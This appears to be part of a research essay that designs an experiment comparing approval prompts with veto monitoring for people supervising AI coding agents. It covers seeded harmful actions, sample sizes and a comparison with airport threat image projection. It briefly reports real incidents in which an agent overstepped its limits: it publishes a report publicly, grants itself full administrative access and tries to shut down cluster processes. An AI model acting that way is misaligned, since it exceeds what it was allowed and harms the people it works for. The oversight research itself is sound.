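A direct test would recruit regular users of coding agents, because new users haven't yet formed habits about prompts. Each person would supervise an agent for two hours in one of the two modes, chosen at random. The experimenters would insert the same seeded actions at the same points in the agent's work. Two further groups would show what happens without a person:

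| Group | What happens to an action | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | It waits for the participant's answer | Comparison of the two modes |
| Monitoring | It runs unless the participant stops it | Comparison of the two modes |
| Automated review | An AI model allows or blocks it | Shows whether a person does better than a model |
| No supervision | It runs | Shows how much harm the agent avoids or repairs by itself |

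The last two groups need no participants. The experimenters can run them on copies of the same sessions, as often as they like.

Everyone in the first two groups should also have the same paid job to do, such as writing documentation. People monitor machines much better when they have nothing else to do, but most users of agents have other work.

In the same amount of time, participants will see fewer actions under approval than under monitoring, because the agent has to wait for answers. If the agent takes 155 actions an hour when uninterrupted, and half of them trigger a prompt that takes 8 seconds to answer, a participant would see about 265 actions in two hours under approval and 310 under monitoring. The experimenters should therefore place all the seeded actions within the first 250. One group may also spend more of its two hours supervising, so the experimenters should report harm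 prevented per minute of supervision as well as per seeded action.

Real incidents are a good source of seeded actions. Anthropic describes three that its automated reviewer blocked inside the company. In one, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The third was an attempt to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. Some seeded actions should also divide the harm among several steps, as in the salary case.

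Several people should agree on which actions are harmful before the test begins. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the majority verdict of three simulated reviewers matched the author's label only 74% of the time.

### Counting harm prevented

A seeded action should count as stopped only if the harm hasn't happened by the end of the session. A participant who stops the agent for an unrelated reason gets full credit, as in the experiment by Tang and colleagues.

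Under monitoring, the experimenters need to fix a veto window for each seeded action in advance. It might be half a second for an instant payment, thirty seconds for an email with a sending delay, and the rest of the session for an action on a backed-up folder. The software should record when each veto arrives within that window. *Mirror Eyes* (2025), an experiment on a robot whose eyes help people understand what it is doing, similarly compared when people told the robot to stop with when it could have completed the mistaken action.

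Even without supervision, an agent sometimes notices its own mistake before it causes harm. To account for this, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark where AI models do the supervising, restore the exact state before a chosen action, replace the action, and let the same agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original action and count only the difference between the two sets of runs. This comparison matters because the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time when they restarted failed runs from a random step and changed nothing.

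The group without supervision shows how many seeded actions end harmlessly anyway. If 15 of 100 do, and 40 of 100 end harmlessly under monitoring, the supervisors prevented 25 harms.

Showing people a recording afterwards and asking which actions were harmful would be a cheaper test, but could give misleading answers. GPT-6.1 Sol, one model that Canale and Soulis tested, raised the success rate of failing runs by 45.2 percentage points when it knew the whole run and that the run had failed, but by only 30.6 points when it had to step in as the run unfolded. In the second case, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. People may differ from this model, but they too could recognise a harmful action in hindsight and miss it at the time.

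### Rare harm and the first seeded action

The main difficulty is deciding how often to insert seeded actions. Frequent ones make people more alert than they would be at work, but rare ones require a very long experiment. At a rate of one in 5,800 actions, the earlier estimate for severe evasion of monitoring, a seeded action would appear about once every 37 hours of agent work. Showing one to each of 400 people would therefore take almost 15,000 hours.

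A workable compromise is to base the main comparison on the first seeded action each person sees, because nothing earlier in the session has given them a reason to expect one. Results from any later seeded actions would show how much the first one changed their behaviour.

The first seeded action should appear at a random position from the 20th action to the 250th, with the same positions used in both modes. In Anthropic's test, the late positions may have gone only to people who click quickly. That would not happen here because everyone works for the same two hours.

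The order of later seeded actions should be random too. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people judged an AI model's answers to questions about seven videos. The odds that a person would choose to hand over more of a similar task rose by 22% with each further video. But the earlier participants all saw the videos in the same order, so for them the effect of experience was mixed up with differences between the videos.

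### How many people the experiment needs

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands at approval prompts, or roughly 14%. Suppose monitoring would raise this to 25%, which seems large enough to matter to a firm choosing between the modes. With one seeded action per person, the number of people needed in each mode is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

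where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that if the modes were equally good, chance would produce a significant difference in only 5% of experiments. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Filling in the numbers gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.1204 + 0.1875) / 0.0121 ≈ 200.

The experiment would therefore need about 200 people per mode. Smaller differences take far more people, because the difference is squared:

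| Catch rates to tell apart | People per mode |
|---|---|
| 14% and 30% | About 100 |
| 14% and 25% | About 200 |
| 14% and 20% | About 610 |

Showing each person several seeded actions reduces the number of people, but by less than one might hope. Someone who misses one seeded action will probably miss the next, so the second answer adds less information than an answer from a new person would. With *m* seeded actions per person, the number of people needed becomes

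*n* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] / *m*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results on different seeded actions. If *ρ* is 0, five actions from one person are worth as much as one action from each of five people. If *ρ* is 1, the extra actions add nothing. That would be the case if 14% of people caught everything and the rest caught nothing.

No study of agent supervision has reported *ρ* for seeded actions, so a pilot would have to measure it. If half the participants catch 29% of the seeded actions and the other half catch 5%, as in the earlier example of careful and hasty testers, *ρ* is about 0.1.

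| Seeded actions per person | People per mode if *ρ* = 0.1 | If *ρ* = 0.3 | If *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 80 | 107 | 134 |
| 5 | 56 | 88 | 120 |
| 10 | 38 | 74 | 110 |

The test needs at least 200 × *ρ* people, however many seeded actions each person sees. The same correction applies to existing studies. Hossain and colleagues had 120 decisions about harmful actions for each prompt design, but from only 20 people. If *ρ* were 0.3, those decisions would carry as much information as 48 decisions from 48 different people.

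The formula corrects for similar answers from the same person but not for the extra alertness that seeded actions cause, so the main comparison should still rely on each person's first seeded action. The experimenters should also draw the seeded actions from a large pool. If everyone saw the same three, the result might depend on something peculiar to those three.

### Fictional threats in airport luggage

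Airports have a similar problem, because real bombs are so rare that nobody could measure how often security officers miss them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the software records whether the officer detects it. This also gives officers frequent feedback, which real threats almost never provide.

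According to *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018), the projected images increase officers' attention and motivation. An airport that always uses projection gets this benefit every day. But an experimenter who inserts test actions to measure how well people supervise agents will overestimate how much they catch in ordinary work, where nobody inserts anything.

The records can also show how performance changes over a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. It fell by only 2% at first, then faster. The EU lets officers inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes during that time.

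Projection works only if the fictional threats look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the images look artificial, which could undermine the method. An officer who learns to recognise flaws in the projected images could score very highly and still miss a real bomb.

### Inserting an action that never runs

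A similar system for agents would sit between the agent and its tools and change only what the supervisor sees. Under approval, it can replace the text of a prompt, as in Anthropic's test. If the supervisor approves the seeded action during real work, the system should show the original command and ask again, because the supervisor has not yet judged that command.

Monitoring is harder to imitate. The software would pause the agent, display the seeded action as if it had just started, and send nothing to the tools. If the supervisor vetoes the action in time, the software displays a message that it was a test and the agent resumes. If they don't, the software records a miss when the veto window closes. Until it reveals the test, the software must also show the effects the action would have had. For example, a folder that the seeded action "deleted" must disappear from the supervisor's view.

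In a test environment, the experimenters can also add the seeded action to the agent's own record of the session and simulate its effects on a disposable copy of the project. The agent then responds to a refusal as if the action had been its own idea, so the experiment includes any harm the agent does by trying another way.

The seeded action also has to fit the steps before it. If an agent that has been correcting invoice dates tries to delete a photo library, someone who has followed its work will notice at once, while someone who sees only an approval prompt may not. Monitoring would then look better than it is. The experimenters could mix seeded actions with harmful actions that agents have attempted and ask other people to tell them apart. If those people do better than chance, the seeded actions are not realistic enough.

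### Replays, real projects and harmless actions

A recording shows every participant the same actions, but it can't respond freely when someone intervenes. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a study that used a replay to keep the events, the agent's steps and the timing of errors the same for two interfaces. When a participant intervened, the software chose among branches the researchers had written beforehand. Participants passed 12 of 35 checks with each interface, but the researchers warn that this doesn't show the two would work equally well outside the replay. A sensible compromise is to replay a recording up to the first seeded action and let a live agent continue from there.

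People may supervise more carefully in their own projects than in a test environment, but those projects differ from one another and contain private files, so it makes sense to start with a test environment and then run a field trial inside a company. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) shows that companies can run large field trials, although the one it describes did not compare approval with veto. In August 2024, Alibaba ran a 17-day randomised experiment with 647 customer service workers, some of whom supervised an AI agent during their normal work.

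A field trial should let people turn prompts off, as many users do, but still count those people in their original group. Otherwise, only the most patient people would remain in the approval group. A trial that lasts several weeks would also show habituation that develops too slowly to appear in a two-hour session. A two-hour session is still long enough for more than 130 approval prompts, and Anthropic's testers did worst after 50.

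The experimenters should also measure how often each mode blocks harmless actions. They should test ordinary actions and some harmless ones that look alarming. The collection in *Oversight Has a Capacity* includes 12 of the alarming kind, such as a command that deletes a folder of downloaded packages, which a programmer can download again. The experimenters should also record whether the agent finished the task and how long it took.

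### Consent and eye tracking

Participants who know they will see harmful actions will look for them, so, as in Anthropic's test, they should not know which behaviour the experimenters are measuring. A consent form could say that the session includes simulated events and that the researchers will explain its full purpose at the end. Participants could then withdraw their data. Because this involves some deception, an ethics board should review the plan. Yan, whose study used an openly simulated assistant, had no access to an ethics board.

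Consent is harder at work, where an employer might punish people for missing a seeded action. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, discuss testing whether people who approve agents' actions at banks have become habituated. They say such tests need labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. They also leave open whether the tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. In a field trial, the employer should therefore see only group-level results.

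An eye tracker would show whether people who missed a seeded action had looked at it. But people may watch more carefully if they know someone is recording their gaze. The experimenters could use the tracker with a random half of the participants and check whether the other half catch fewer seeded actions.

### Which results would favour which mode

The experimenters should publish their analysis plan before they start. Yan did this but did not specify in advance how small a difference in completed tasks would be treated as negligible, so could not claim that the three designs were equally good on that measure.

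The main analysis should compare the modes separately for reversible and irreversible actions, with half the participants in each mode seeing a reversible action first. Making two comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so each should use a significance threshold of 2.5%. This changes 1.96 in the formula to 2.24 and raises the number of people needed to about 240 per mode for each type of action, or 960 in all. Yan excluded 8 of 121 submissions. At that rate, the experimenters would have to recruit just over 1,000 people, about as many as Anthropic did.

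| Irreversible actions | Reversible actions | What the result would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prevents more harm | Approval prevents more harm | Approval for both |
| Monitoring prevents more harm | Monitoring prevents more harm | Monitoring for both |
| Approval prevents more harm | Monitoring prevents more harm | A mixture by type of action |
| Approval prevents more harm | No clear difference | Approval for irreversible actions, and whichever mode costs less time for the rest |
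| No clear difference | No clear difference | Neither mode |

If the experiment found no clear difference, one mode could still have a small advantage. With 240 people in each group and catch rates near 14%, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, so the experiment could rule out only a large advantage.

Two other results would change these conclusions. If the automated reviewer prevented more harm than people did in either mode, a firm should not rely on a person alone. If the mode that prevented more harm also blocked over five percentage points more harmless actions than the other, the firm would have to weigh the harm it prevents against the work it holds up.

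Approval will almost certainly catch more harmful instant payments than monitoring will. The experimenters should therefore include irreversible actions with longer veto windows, such as the email that waits thirty seconds before it goes out, where either mode could catch more.

If the results favour a mixture of the two modes, that mixture would still need its own test. People who get one prompt an hour might read it more carefully than people who get 70, or they might have lost track of the agent's work by the time the prompt arrives.
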